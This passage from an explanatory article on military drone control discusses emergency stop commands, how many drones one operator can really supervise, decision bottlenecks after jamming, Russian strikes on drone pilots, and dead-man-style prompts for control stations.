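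Being close to a vehicle is also no help without a way to take control of it. The captain whose support vessel capsized off California in June 2025 was a tow rope away from the drone boat but had no way to stop it. Nearby crews need their own stop command, and the vehicle has to accept it even when its main control station is sending different orders. An enemy who captured that command could also stop the vehicle, so the command needs the same protection as any other order.

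People can also recover vehicles that have stopped. This works best at sea, where a boat can drift until help arrives, as the idled Navy boats did until crews towed them in. A quadcopter can wait only as long as its battery lasts. On land, somebody has to enter the jammed area to fetch the vehicle, which may be carrying explosives. Stopping is therefore a much better default for a supply robot behind the front than for an armed one between opposing forces.

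### What does it mean to direct 100 drones?

Even with a perfect link, one person can supervise only a limited number of drones. The 2007 limit of five vehicles and the figure of 100 that RUSI's Robert Tollast gave in 2026 apply to different jobs. In the mid-2000s, small experiments took weeks to plan, and operators had to attend to each vehicle regularly to control it reliably. Today an operator can enter one plan for a whole group in a mission-planning app, and software flies the routes. Tollast adds that letting the drones change route or return by themselves when they encounter jamming would not be technically difficult.

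Researchers who study teams of people and robots often estimate the limit like this:

number of vehicles = 1 + (time a vehicle can be left alone / time it needs from the operator)

If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for 80 seconds, one person can manage 1 + 80/20 = 5 drones. To manage 100 at 20 seconds each, the operator must be able to leave each drone alone for 99 × 20 seconds, or 33 minutes. A higher number of drones per operator therefore mostly means that each drone gets less supervision, and does not show that people have become better at supervising.

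That is fine while the drones are following their routes, but the estimate assumes they need help at different times. If 20 of them find possible targets together and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each, the last drone waits more than six minutes. At 25 metres per second, it has flown another 9.5 km by then. The operator could spend two seconds on each target instead and reach the last one after 38 seconds, but two seconds is hardly enough to tell a fuel lorry from a milk tanker.

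This gets worse when jamming ends. If a jammer cuts off all 100 drones for five minutes, they may all report back within the same few seconds, some off course and others with new targets. A force that wants real human approval of attacks should therefore base the size of the group on how many decisions may arrive at once, and that size could be far below 100. The software can also present the most urgent decisions first and keep the other drones waiting in a safe area.

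Planning software has clear benefits. Tollast points to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without such tools, are less efficient than smaller ones. The figure of 100 measures how many drones one person can direct, not how many of the drones' mistakes that person would catch.

### Operators as targets

An enemy can also attack the person instead of the link. Watling writes that Russian forces use drones to find Ukrainian drone pilots, command posts and radars, then strike them with artillery, rockets, fibre-optic drones and glide bombs. The aim is to push the pilots further from the front, which shortens their drones' reach and leaves fewer reconnaissance drones in the air. Russian infantry also slips forward in groups of two to five, which forces Ukrainian crews to search the ground in front of their own lines and gives Russia more chances to locate them.

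Russian strikes on drone pilots make jamming more effective even when they miss, because pilots who move back to survive have a weaker link to their drones. If a pilot moves from 5 km to 10 km from the drone, the same jamming becomes four times as strong relative to the pilot's signal.

Pilots are also hard to replace. Tollast writes that Ukraine trained only 5,000 drone operators in 2025 and that the British Army has several hundred for tactical drones. Each operator depends on drivers, bomb makers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare, so losing these support staff can also ground a unit's drones.

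Having one operator direct 100 drones puts fewer people in danger but makes each operator more important. A second control station elsewhere could take over, but if both stations use the same type of radio, the enemy might find them in the same search. The second operator would also need time to understand what the 100 drones are doing mid-mission.

If an operator dies or flees, the control station may keep transmitting a valid signal, so the drones' lost-link behaviour might not start. Railways solved a similar problem with devices that stop a train if the driver does not respond at regular intervals. A control station could also prompt its operator regularly and, after a missed response, hand the drones to another operator or switch them to their default behaviour. But a busy operator may also miss the prompt, and frequent prompts would add to the workload when the operator is busiest.
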